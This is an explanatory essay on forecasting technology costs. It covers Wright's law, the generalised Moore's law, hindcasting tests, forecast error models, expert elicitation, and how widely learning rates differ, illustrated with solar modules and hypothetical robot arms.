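# When One Technology's Rate of Progress Can Forecast Another's

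## What a progress rate is, and what it means to borrow one

Many technologies get cheaper or better at a rate that stays fairly steady for decades. A forecaster can measure how fast a technology has improved so far and project that rate forward, and company managers and governments have long based plans on such projections. The rates differ greatly between technologies. After adjusting for inflation, a watt of solar panel capacity cost about 2,330 times as much in 1956 as in 2013, while coal cost about the same in 2013 as in 1890 (Farmer and Lafond, *How predictable is technological progress?*, 2015).

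Extending a technology's past trend requires enough data to show a trend. Artificial intelligence is improving very fast, and many people expect it to make robots capable of general physical work, but such robots have only a short record of prices and sales. To forecast what one will cost in ten years, a forecaster has to use a rate from other technologies, such as cars, solar panels, or perhaps AI itself. A technology's past data are its own record, and a rate taken from other technologies is a borrowed rate. Whether a borrowed rate applies to robots depends first on what kind of rate it is.

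### Cost, performance and output

Three quantities can change at a steady yearly percentage, and people call all of them progress or growth. Cost is the price of one unit, adjusted for inflation. Performance is how much one unit does. Output is how many units producers make, either in a year or in total since the first one. The price of a robot arm may fall by 10% a year, the weight it can lift may rise by 10% a year, and the number of arms the industry ships may rise by 10% a year, but none of these changes implies the others.

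Some measures combine cost and performance, such as watts per dollar, which is the inverse of the cost of solar capacity. Others leave out price. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, put the improvement rate of batteries at about 7% a year, but they measure energy stored per kilogram, so the figure can't be used to forecast what a battery will cost.

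The unit itself can also change. A transistor in a modern chip and a separate transistor from the 1960s are hardly the same product, and the price per television set doesn't reflect all the ways the sets have improved. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues accepted this crudeness in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) and used inflation-adjusted cost per unit because it allows comparison across very different products.

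### Wright's law

The idea that cost falls in a regular way as output grows goes back to aircraft. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published graphs of airplane cost against each airplane's place in the production sequence, which looked like straight lines on logarithmic scales. He had little data. According to Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, one of Wright's cases had fewer than 150 airplanes and another fewer than 40. Wright attributed the fall in cost to practical causes such as workers becoming more proficient, fewer changes to disrupt them, set-up time spread over more units, and tooling that let less skilled people do the job. Thompson noted in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012) that military buyers had used the idea for at least a decade by then, and that Wright took care not to call the result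 a learning curve.

Wright's law, also called the experience curve, has the form

C = C₁ × Z^(−w)

where C is the cost of a unit, Z is cumulative production (all units ever made up to that point), C₁ is the cost of the first unit and w is the experience exponent. If Z doubles, cost falls to 2^(−w) of what it was, whatever the starting point. The learning rate is the percentage fall per doubling, 1 − 2^(−w). A typical published exponent is 0.32, which McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, illustrate with a case where the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. The next 20% fall then takes another 200 items, and the one after that another 400.

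It is often more convenient to use the number of doublings of cumulative production that halves the cost, which is 1/w. When w is 0.32, that is about 3.1 doublings, or nearly nine times the cumulative production. The table converts some measured exponents. Those for named products come from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), except the B-17 bomber's, which comes from Mishina.

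| Experience exponent w | Fall per doubling | Doublings that halve the cost | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 5% | 14 | Wind turbines |
| 0.24 | 15% | 4.3 | Beer |
| 0.32 | 20% | 3.1 | Typical published value |
| 0.38 | 23% | 2.6 | Photovoltaic (solar) modules |
| 0.47 | 28% | 2.1 | Labour hours per B-17 |
| 0.91 | 47% | 1.1 | Hard disk drives |

The B-17 row is about labour, which fell much more than price did. Boeing's main Seattle plant used 142,837 direct labour hours per airframe in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944, a fall of 89%. The price the US government paid fell by only 40% between the first and last mass-produced versions, partly because materials made up most of an airplane's cost (the later airplanes were also better armed). A forecast of bomber prices that borrowed the 28% would have been far too optimistic.

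The exponent also depends on whether C stands for the cost of the latest unit or the average cost of all units so far. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, a page from the US Government Accountability Office's cost-estimating guide, traces the averaging method to Wright. Under this method, if the first 10 units cost $100 each on average and the curve has a 90% slope, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. For long production runs both versions have the same exponent, but the latest unit costs less than the average.

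Records rarely go back to the first unit, so researchers have to guess how much was produced before the records begin. Lafond and colleagues divide the first recorded year's production by the growth rate of production. When production barely grows, this gives a huge starting stock, which makes cumulative production grow more slowly and raises the estimated exponent.

### The generalised Moore's law and the two collections of data

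The simpler alternative leaves production out and uses only the calendar. Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised Moore's law extends the pattern to any technology:

C = C₀ × e^(−mt)

where t is time in years, C₀ is the cost at the start and m is a rate particular to the technology. Cost halves every 0.69/m years. For slow technologies m is nearly the same as the yearly percentage fall (0.05 means 4.9%), but for fast ones it isn't: the 0.593 that Lafond and colleagues found for hard disk drives means a fall of about 45% a year. For performance the sign flips, and the quantity grows instead of shrinking.

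Most of the measured values of m and w come from two collections. The Santa Fe Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute, holds yearly costs or prices for chemicals, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods and food, often with production figures. Nagy and colleagues used the 62 technologies that had at least ten consecutive years of both cost or price and production data. Farmer and Lafond later started with 66 cost series, mostly from the same source, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* charts the 66 series publicly. The researchers used the data they could find, so the collection is not a representative sample.

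The second collection, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), contains performance data. Christopher Benson and Christopher Magee gathered most of it, and Triulzi and Magee published it in full. It has 398 observations for 30 technologies. Each technology has a measure that suits it, such as watts per kilogram for combustion engines, transistors per chip for processors and bushels per acre for hybrid corn. The improvement rate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of performance against time, using only the record-breaking observations.

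Solar modules appear in both collections, so their rates can be compared. Triulzi and Magee's rate is 0.095, Farmer and Lafond's is 0.10, and Lafond and colleagues, with a longer series, got 0.121. These are close, but over twenty years the lowest leaves the price at 15% of its starting level and the highest at 9%. The choice of years and measure noticeably changes the forecast even when the rate isn't borrowed from another technology.

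### Sahal's identity

Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law look like rival theories, one about experience and the other about time. In 1979 Sahal pointed out that they coincide whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. Suppose cost falls at yearly rate m and cumulative production grows at yearly rate r:

C = C₀ × e^(−mt) and Z = Z₀ × e^(rt), so e^t = (Z/Z₀)^(1/r)

C = C₀ × (Z/Z₀)^(−m/r)

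That is Wright's law with w = m/r. For photovoltaics, Lafond and colleagues estimated m at 0.121 and r at 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, which matches their separate estimate of w from the changes in cost and production. At these rates, cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years, and cost halved after 2.6 doublings, or 5.7 years.

Nagy and colleagues compared the two sides of the identity across their 62 technologies and found them nearly equal. Part of the reason is that cumulative production, Z, is a running total, which smooths out booms and slumps. Z therefore tends to grow at a steady exponential rate even when annual production is erratic. The two sides match less closely when the growth of Z is itself erratic. Wind turbines, whose cumulative production grew at widely varying rates, have an m/r of 0.11 but a directly estimated exponent of 0.07.

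In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) measured experience by patents and revenue instead of units produced for 28 technologies. The exponent changed with the measure of experience, but the yearly rate did not. Where patenting did not grow exponentially, the identity gave poor estimates, even though performance still improved exponentially with time. They concluded that Moore's law better describes long-run change across many designs, and that experience curves may fit a single design in a single factory.

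A yearly rate of progress and an experience exponent can't be borrowed interchangeably, because the yearly rate also depends on how fast output grows. Hard disk drives and geothermal electricity have the same experience exponent, 0.91, in Lafond and colleagues' data. Yet the cost of hard disks fell by about 45% a year and the cost of geothermal electricity by about 5%, because cumulative production grew by 84% a year for hard disks and 5% for geothermal electricity.

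Suppose a forecaster has no price history for a robot arm and borrows the photovoltaic exponent of 0.38. If cumulative production of arms grows by 10% a year, the price falls by 3.6% a year and is down 30% after a decade. If cumulative production doubles every year, the price falls by 23% a year and is down 93% after a decade. Both forecasts use the same exponent, and they differ because they assume different growth in production.

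A forecaster who borrows the yearly rate still makes that assumption, but less visibly. Applying photovoltaics' 11% yearly fall in cost to arms whose cumulative production grows by 10% a year implies an exponent of about 1.27, or a 58% fall per doubling. Only four of the 51 products in Lafond and colleagues' data have a higher exponent. Output of all four grew very slowly, and the extreme values partly result from the guess about early production. Milk's exponent of 2.59 would mean an 83% improvement per doubling, but at its growth rate a doubling takes about a century.

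If progress comes with time regardless of how much anyone produces, a yearly rate can be borrowed without accounting for output. But that premise is a claim about causes, and a good fit to past data cannot establish it when output rose along with time.

### What a forecaster can borrow

People who say robots will "follow the solar curve" could be making any of several claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

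A forecaster who borrows a progress rate may be borrowing only the shape of the curve. Suppose there are eight years of price data for robot arms. The forecaster assumes that the prices follow an exponential, as the prices of many other products have, and estimates the slope from those eight years alone. Nagy and colleagues found that information technologies improve faster than other technologies but along the same kind of curve, and they treated each technology as a draw from one common family, with parameters specific to that technology.

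Forecasters may also borrow the typical size of forecast errors from other technologies. Eight years of prices are enough to estimate a slope, but not to judge well how far off it could be. Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of cost as a random walk, with an average yearly fall plus a random shock. The typical size of the shocks, called volatility, differs between technologies. Once they scale each forecast error by that volatility, and adjust for how far ahead the forecast reached and how many years of data it used, the errors of all 53 technologies roughly follow one distribution. Using this distribution and solar's own slope, they estimated a probability of about 5% that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as they did in 2013.

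Borrowing the slope itself is a much bigger step. The forecaster picks a reference class, a group of past technologies that supposedly resemble the new one, and uses its average slope or its range. The success of a common shape and a common error distribution doesn't support this, because the researchers got those results by letting every technology keep its own slope. A more refined version predicts the slope from patents. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) uses this approach to estimate yearly performance improvement rates for 1,757 technologies, nearly all the technologies one could define. The method assumes that the relationship between patents and improvement in technologies with measured rates also holds for the rest. Even for the measured technologies, the fit can be loose. In Triulzi and Magee's data, the patent estimate for batteries is 12% a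 year, while the measured rate is 7%.

A forecaster may instead claim a causal link, meaning that progress in one technology contributes to progress in another through a shared part or shared knowledge, which economists call a spillover. The two rates need not be alike. Hard drives and transistors improve for unrelated physical reasons, as Farmer and Lafond point out, but the two industries are linked because computers need both. If processors make up a fifth of a robot's cost, making them free would give a one-time cut of a fifth. Better software might do far more by making the same arm useful for more jobs, and that gain would show up in performance, and perhaps in sales, long before it showed up in the arm's price.

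## How well a technology's own record predicts its future

A borrowed rate is worth using only if it forecasts better than the technology's own record does. Researchers can use hindcasting to measure how well a technology's own record predicts its future. They pick a past year, make a forecast using only the data up to that year, and compare the forecast with what happened.

### Six formulas and 62 technologies

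Nagy and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on their 62 technologies, whose records span 10 to 39 years. They compared six formulas, including Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, and the generalised Moore's law. Goddard's formula uses the current year's output instead of cumulative production, on the theory that products get cheaper because factories get bigger. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's formula uses both annual and cumulative production, and Nordhaus's uses both time and cumulative production.

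For every technology and every possible starting year, the researchers fitted each formula to the earlier data and forecast the cost in all the later years. Nordhaus's formula fitted the past well but forecast badly, which is typical of overfitting. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so their effects on cost can't be separated using a short record. The researchers dropped that formula and compared the other five using 37,745 forecast errors.

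Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law. Goddard's formula did worse at short horizons, and the formula with both kinds of production did worse at long ones. For all five formulas, the square root of the error (measured as a base-10 logarithm) started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 with each extra year of horizon. A typical forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty.

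Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the formulas. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

The comparison also favours Wright's law somewhat. A Moore's law forecast requires only a date, but a Wright's law forecast requires the cumulative production on that date. A hindcast can use the actual figure, but someone making a real forecast has to predict it.

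### Cost as a random walk

Nagy and colleagues drew a trend line through the past data and read their forecasts off the line. If this year's cost is above the line, the forecast for next year drops back to it. Farmer and Lafond instead start from the latest cost and extend the average past change:

log(cost next year) = log(cost this year) − m + shock

Here m is the average yearly fall. In this random walk, a price spike permanently raises the starting point for later years.

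A forecast can start from a technology's long-run trend or from its latest price. In 2009, material costs had pushed solar prices above trend, so the forecast by Nagy and colleagues showed a sharp drop in the first year, whereas a random walk forecast would have started from the high price. Neither approach is always right, but Lafond and colleagues found that in most of their data cost did not reliably return to a fixed relationship with cumulative production, which favours the random walk.

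Farmer and Lafond tested the model on their 53 technologies. They deliberately based each forecast on only five yearly changes, which take six years of data to observe, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. The short windows let them make many forecasts, 6,391 in all.

### The size of the error

If the shocks are independent from year to year, the variance of the forecast error in log cost is

variance = K² × (τ + τ²/n)

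where K is the volatility (the standard deviation of the yearly shocks), τ is the horizon in years and n is the number of yearly changes the forecaster has observed.

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. Each year adds a shock with variance K², so after τ years the total variance is K²τ. Even a forecaster who knew the true average rate would face this error.

The τ²/n term comes from not knowing the true rate. Averaging n yearly changes gives an estimated rate with a standard error of K/√n. The forecast applies this same estimate every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is K²τ²/n. This is a larger source of error than future shocks only when the horizon is longer than the record.

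Lafond and colleagues measured K at 0.153 for photovoltaics. With five observed changes and a horizon of ten years, the term in brackets is 10 + 100/5 = 30. The variance is therefore 0.0234 × 30 = 0.70, and the standard deviation is 0.84. Since this is in natural logarithms, one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.84, or about 2.3, in either direction. At solar's average rate, the median forecast is that the price will fall to 30% of its starting level in ten years, with a one-standard-deviation range of 13% to 69%.

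The table shows the same factor for other records and horizons, with K still at 0.153.

| Yearly changes observed (n) | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

A longer record helps most at long horizons. But at ten years, even an infinitely long record would bring the factor down only to 1.6, because future shocks would remain. Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept falling as they lengthened the window up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window for which enough of their technologies had data. They concluded that forecasters should use all available data.

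The calculation uses a value of K estimated from 41 years of solar data, but a forecaster with only five yearly changes would have to estimate K from those five. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the expected squared error by (n − 1)/(n − 3), which is 2 when n is 5. If the forecaster's estimate of K happened to be 0.153, the calculation's factor of 2.3 would become about 3.3.

Volatility also varies greatly between technologies. With five changes and a ten-year horizon, the factor is 1.1 for milk (K = 0.023) and about 8 for DRAM computer memory (K = 0.383). Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are usually more volatile, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the improvement rate. They knew of no reason to expect this beforehand. So forecasters can be fairly sure that a fast-improving technology will get much cheaper, but very unsure how much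 cheaper.

### What the other technologies contribute

This formula let Farmer and Lafond put the errors of all 53 technologies on one scale by dividing each error by the technology's volatility and by the square root of τ + τ²/n. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should follow Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with fatter tails than the normal distribution when the record is short.

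At first, the real squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted. The cause was autocorrelation, meaning that unusually fast or slow progress in one year tends to continue into the next. Such deviations cancel out less than independent ones would, so errors grow faster.

Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, θ, for how much of one year's shock carries into the next. Most of their series were too short to estimate θ reliably for each technology, so they used one value for all. The average of the separate estimates was about 0.25, but the forecast errors best matched the predicted distribution at 0.63. To check, they generated 10,000 artificial datasets and measured how far each differed from the predicted distribution. The real errors were consistent with 0.63 and not with 0.25 or zero.

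Using 0.63 in the solar example raises the standard deviation from 0.84 to 1.09, so one standard deviation is a factor of 3 in either direction. Using 0.25 gives a factor of about 2.7.

Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast takes only θ from other technologies. Its slope of 10% a year and volatility of 0.15 come from solar's own 33 yearly changes. The other 52 technologies also give a reason to trust the error bars, since the same method produced error bars of about the right width for them. But the other technologies don't affect the central forecast, so the results support borrowing an error model but not a slope.

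The tests have two weaknesses that matter for a new technology. Farmer and Lafond tested only technologies that had improved significantly, which excluded nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, and crude oil. Early in a technology's life, a forecaster doesn't know whether it will improve. Also, in forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall more slowly than the model predicted, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

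### Why Wright's law and Moore's law nearly tie

Lafond and colleagues extended the method to Wright's law. They used 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. They related each year's change in log cost to that year's change in log cumulative production, again using windows of five changes. They then forecast costs using actual future production.

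The two laws were almost equally accurate. When one forecast too high a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly more accurate at the longest horizons, but there were few forecasts to compare there.

The error formula for Wright's law shows why. When past production data are available, the variance is approximately

σ² × (τ + (τ²/n) × f² / (p² + s²))

where σ is the volatility left over after accounting for production, p is the average past growth rate of cumulative production, s is the year-to-year scatter of that growth and f is its future growth rate. If growth has been perfectly steady and continues at the same rate, s is zero and f equals p. The formula then becomes the one for Moore's law.

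Wright's law does better only when past growth has been uneven. If cost fell faster in years when production surged, the surges would help to estimate the exponent. But cumulative production rarely surges, because a running total smooths out swings in output. Lafond and colleagues showed that the scatter in the growth of cumulative production is approximately √tanh(g/2) times the scatter in the growth of annual production, where g is the growth rate of production. At g = 0.1, the scatter for cumulative production is about 22% of the scatter for annual production. For primary magnesium, the scatter was 0.63 for annual production and 0.21 for cumulative production.

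When production is expected to speed up, Wright's law predicts faster progress, while Moore's law predicts no change in the rate. The Wright forecast also becomes less certain, as the f² in the formula shows, because any error in the exponent is applied to more doublings. Suppose solar had a five-year record of steady growth and production then grew twice as fast for a decade. Even if Wright's law held exactly, the typical error would rise from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of 4. A forecast of falling robot prices that relies on a sudden boom in robot production would have the same problem.

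The near tie also depends on giving each product a single production count. *The structure of technological learning* looked at electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. A forecaster has to decide whether different types of electrolyser share experience, whether regions do, and whether installation improves along with the core equipment. Different reasonable answers led to materially different cost projections, even with the same learning rate.

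### Models against experts

The usual alternative to extending a trend is expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of future costs and their probabilities. This is often the only option for a new technology with no cost data.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues checked expert and model-based cost forecasts for six energy technologies against costs in 2019. They made the model-based forecasts from various past years, using four models based on either time or cumulative installed capacity.

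The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by CMCC, a co-author's research institute, the models' medians were also closer to the real cost for five of the six technologies. The experts did poorly partly because they were overconfident. In the study's forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, they generally gave narrower ranges than the models did.

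Both approaches were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is that policies and markets changed across the whole energy sector at once. If so, the six technologies are closer to one case than to six independent ones. None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead, and Farmer and Lafond found the opposite error at long horizons, where progress was a little slower than forecast. A standard correction for pessimism would therefore be a mistake outside energy, and perhaps within it.

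The comparison could include only technologies with cost data, so it shows little about how experts and models compare when there is no record. An older test suggests that experts do better in fields with a strong trend. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) examined 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Albright asked whether Moore's law had made computing easier to predict. The forecasts were about whether something would happen by the end of the century, which is easier to predict than what it would cost.

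### How the solar forecasts have turned out

Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast starts from a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013. A 10% yearly fall gives a median of about $0.25 for 2025, in 2013 dollars. With θ at 0.63, their error formula gives a range of about $0.11 to $0.56 at one standard deviation and about $0.05 to $1.27 at two.

The actual price was near the bottom of the wider range. Shaw (2026), in *The factors shaping Chinese module prices*, cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in reporting that Chinese modules sold for $0.07 to $0.09 per watt in 2024 and 2025. That is about a third of the median forecast, and less after adjusting for inflation. The forecast probability of a price that low was well under 10%.

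Part of the gap came from overcapacity rather than better technology, as Chinese manufacturers kept selling modules at those prices, which were below the cost of production. Prices also varied by market. In late November 2025, InfoLink (2025) put Chinese exports to Europe at $0.084 to $0.088 per watt, while modules without Indian-made components sold in India for $0.14 to $0.15. The forecasts are based on a long series of average selling prices, so comparing them with the cheapest Chinese modules exaggerates the error.

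Prices then began to recover. China planned to end its 9% export tax rebate on solar products in April 2026. That January, pv magazine's *China PV module prices expected to hit $0.12/W in H2* (2026) reported that modules were expected to cost about $0.12 per watt in the second half of the year. The research firm Rystad Energy expected the rise to be short-lived, according to PV Tech's *Rising Chinese module prices will be ‘short-term’, says Rystad Energy*. At $0.12, modules would still cost about half the 2013 forecast's median for 2026.

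This episode shows a drawback of starting from the latest price. A random-walk forecast started at $0.08 in 2025 would carry the effect of the glut into every later year, and one started a year later at $0.12 would be 50% higher throughout. A trend line is less affected by one unusual year, though it does poorly when the trend itself changes.

Nagy and colleagues also used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. We can't check their forecast using module prices alone, because the cost of solar electricity also depends on installation, interest rates and sunshine.

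Solar is a poor guide to how well trend forecasts do in general, since people talk about it largely because its price fell so far. Still, *Clean technology cost projections*, which collects published estimates for solar, wind, batteries and hydrogen, notes that many of the projections used in energy models remain too pessimistic, especially for solar and batteries.

### Forecasting production as well as cost

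*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. It brings the cost models together with research on patent networks and on diffusion curves, which track how a technology spreads. Diffusion curves fill the largest gap in Wright's law, which needs a forecast of production to predict the cost on a given date.

Wright's law predicts a technology's cost from its cumulative production, which planners can sometimes choose. It can therefore give each production scenario its own costs, provided that production actually causes costs to fall. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) estimated the future cost of the energy system under three scenarios and found that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with staying on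 fossil fuels.

*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for forecasting how fast a technology will spread when its use follows an S-curve, growing quickly at first and then levelling off. The median forecast is that solar will supply about 85 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today, but the 90% range is very wide, from 18 to 290.

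The top of that range is 16 times the bottom, or four doublings. If cumulative production differed by the same ratio, solar's experience exponent of 0.38 would make modules nearly three times as expensive at the bottom of the range as at the top. That difference reflects only uncertainty about production, not shocks to cost or error in the exponent.

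## How much rates differ, and what a borrowed rate is worth

A few years of data give a very uncertain estimate of a technology's rate of progress, so a forecaster with a short record has good reason to look at other technologies. How much they help depends on how alike their rates are. If every technology's cost fell by about 7% a year, the forecaster could use that figure and ignore the short record, but the average would be nearly useless if rates were scattered evenly between zero and 50%. Most measured rates are fairly close together, and a few are far from the rest.

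### Coal, nuclear power and solar modules

Farmer and Lafond introduce the problem with three technologies related to electricity. Over 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three, with no long-term trend. Nuclear power and solar cells are almost the same age. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use in 1958, on the Vanguard I satellite. Since then, the price of solar modules has fallen more than a thousandfold, while the cost of electricity from new US nuclear plants has roughly doubled or tripled.

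In 1960 a forecaster could reasonably have put nuclear power and solar cells in one reference class, as new sources of electricity based on recent physics. Using either one's later rate of progress to forecast the other would have gotten even the direction of change wrong.

The three series measure different things, which explains some of the contrast. The coal series is the price of a fuel, and the nuclear series is the cost of electricity from a finished plant. The solar series covers only modules, leaving out installation and other equipment, whose costs have fallen more slowly. Making nuclear and coal power cleaner and safer also cost money, and that spending appears in a price series only as a lack of progress. But these differences can't account for most of a gap this large.

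### The range of rates

Lafond and colleagues give yearly rates and experience exponents for all 51 of their products. The table shows some of them, from slowest to fastest yearly improvement.

| Product | Yearly fall in cost | Cost left after ten years | Yearly growth of cumulative production | Experience exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 1.3% | 88% | 1.2% | 1.18 |
| Milk | 2.0% | 82% | 0.7% | 2.59 |
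| Wind turbines | 3.7% | 68% | 43% | 0.07 |
| Isopropyl alcohol | 3.8% | 68% | 2.3% | 1.68 |
| Geothermal electricity | 4.8% | 61% | 5.3% | 0.91 |
| Cars | 7.3% | 47% | 2.7% | 2.83 |
| Photovoltaic modules | 11% | 30% | 37% | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 25% | 5% | 128% | 0.27 |
| DRAM computer memory | 36% | 1% | 89% | 0.68 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.7% | 79% | 0.85 |
| Hard disk drives | 45% | 0.3% | 84% | 0.91 |

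The yearly rate in log units ranges from 0.013 for sodium to 0.593 for hard disks. The median is 0.068, or about 6.6% a year.

Ranking the products by experience exponent gives a very different order, with cars and milk first, although both improved more slowly each year than solar modules did. Their exponents are inflated because their output grew very slowly. Both series also track performance instead of cost, and the one for cars measures experience by distance driven. These exponents are therefore poor choices to borrow for another technology.

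Products that get cheaper at the same yearly rate can also have different exponents if their output grows at different rates. Wind turbines and isopropyl alcohol both got about 4% cheaper each year, but the exponent for isopropyl alcohol is 24 times as large because its cumulative production grew by only 2.3% a year.

Solar modules have a lower exponent than 38 of the other 50 products. Their price fell quickly mainly because cumulative production grew by 37% a year for four decades.

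### Older collections of learning rates

In 1984, long before the Santa Fe database existed, Dutton and Thomas published learning rates for 108 cases from 22 field studies of manufacturing firms, in industries that included electronics, aircraft, steel, clothing and cars. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reproduced their results in its book *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000). Cost fell by 18% per doubling on average, which was also the most common value. At the extremes, it fell by 44–45% in one case and rose by 7–8% in another.

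McDonald and Schrattenholzer (2001), in *Learning Rates for Energy Technologies*, compiled 26 energy data sets. The learning rates ranged from −11% to 37%, with a median of 16–17%, compared with the 19–20% they give for Dutton and Thomas's cases. They concluded that rates from outside energy are useful starting points for energy models until better studies are available. Their comparison supports borrowing a typical rate, since it was about the same for firms making clothes and aircraft as for makers of power equipment. But rates also varied about as widely in both collections, so a modeller who borrows the typical rate has to borrow the wide range too.

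The measured rate for a single technology can depend heavily on the years, the place and the measure. For gas turbines, McDonald and Schrattenholzer list 22% for 1958–1963, 9.9% for 1963–1980 and 13% for the two periods together. For power plants that combine gas and steam turbines, they list −11% for the 1980s and 26% for most of the 1990s. They suggest that a few dominant sellers may have kept prices high in the 1980s.

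Wind power has one of the widest ranges of learning rates, from 4% for the price of larger Danish turbines to 32% for the cost of wind electricity in the United States. Electricity gets cheaper faster than turbines do partly because operators learn to choose better sites and run the turbines for more of the time. After ten doublings, a 4% learning rate would leave 66% of the original cost and a 32% rate would leave 2%, so "borrow the rate from wind" is too vague to be useful unless the forecaster specifies which rate.

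Nuclear power's record also differs between the two sources. McDonald and Schrattenholzer give a learning rate of 5.8% for the construction cost of plants in the rich countries of the OECD between 1975 and 1993. In Farmer and Lafond's series for US nuclear electricity, costs rise by about 14% a year.

Prices can also fall at a different speed from costs. According to the IEA, the price of a new product at first falls more slowly than its cost, because early sellers face little competition. Prices then fall much faster than costs during a shakeout, and afterwards the two move together. For solar modules in the European Union, the learning rate for prices was 16% before the shakeout, 47% during it and 21% afterwards. A forecaster with solar data only from the shakeout would have greatly overestimated the later rate, and would have done better to borrow one from a mature product.

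Later reviews have more studies to draw on, mostly for electricity. In 2015, Rubin and colleagues reviewed learning rates for coal, gas, nuclear, hydroelectric, wind, solar, biomass and geothermal power. According to Haas (2022), they found a significant range among the studies. Samadi's 2018 review set out to extend that work with more recent sources and covers 67 studies from 1997 to 2017. It emphasizes differences in the studies' methods and how researchers should handle the limitations of learning rates.

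Rates from different collections aren't directly comparable. The median exponent in Lafond and colleagues' data is 0.605, a 34% fall per doubling, which is nearly twice the typical value in the older collections. At least part of the difference comes from their correction for early production, which raises exponents. Solar's 23% fall per doubling is below average in their data but above average in the older collections. Taking an exponent from one collection and measuring cumulative production the way another does will bias a forecast even if the reference class is right.

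### What a wrong choice costs

Suppose a new product costs $20,000 and its cumulative production is about to double ten times, a roughly thousandfold increase. With the exponent for wind turbines, the cost would fall to about $12,200 (61% of the original). With the photovoltaic exponent, it would fall to about $1,400 (7%), and with the DRAM exponent, to about $180 (0.9%). None of these three exponents is an artefact of slow output growth.

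For most products, cumulative production takes a long time to double ten times. It takes about 22 years at the historical growth rate of solar's cumulative production, and more than 70 at 10% a year. After a single doubling, the same three exponents give 95%, 77% and 62% of the starting cost. A wrong exponent therefore causes a much smaller error in a short forecast, or in one for a product that is already common.

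Smaller mistakes also matter when someone has to pay for the early, expensive units. McDonald and Schrattenholzer imagine a power technology that starts at $2,000 per kilowatt and has to reach $1,000 to compete. If the learning rate is 20%, producers have to build 9 gigawatts before it competes, at a total extra cost of $2 billion. If the rate is 10%, they have to build 96 gigawatts, at an extra cost of $16 billion. Both rates are common in the older collections.

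The IEA did a similar calculation for solar modules using solar's own record up to 1997. A learning rate of 20% fitted best, which implied a remaining extra cost of $60 billion to make modules competitive. But the data were also consistent with rates of 18% and 22%, which implied $120 billion and $40 billion respectively. A rate borrowed from another technology is usually uncertain by much more than two percentage points.

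### Whether the sector narrows the range

An obvious way to choose a better reference class is to use only technologies from the same sector. Farmer and Lafond label 40 of the 51 products as chemicals, a category that includes metals such as aluminium. The costs of these products fell by 1.3% to 11% a year, and costs for the seven products in energy, food and consumer goods fell at rates within the same range. The other four products are information hardware (laser diodes, DRAM, transistors and hard disks), and their costs fell by 25% to 45% a year, with no product between the two groups.

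The standard deviation of the yearly rates, in log units, is 0.115 for all 51 products, 0.029 without the four hardware products, and 0.028 for chemicals alone. So knowing that a product isn't information hardware greatly narrows the range of likely rates, but also knowing that it is a chemical hardly narrows it further.

The fast group may extend beyond computing. Farmer and Lafond also have 13 years of data on DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by about 57% a year, faster than any of the hardware.

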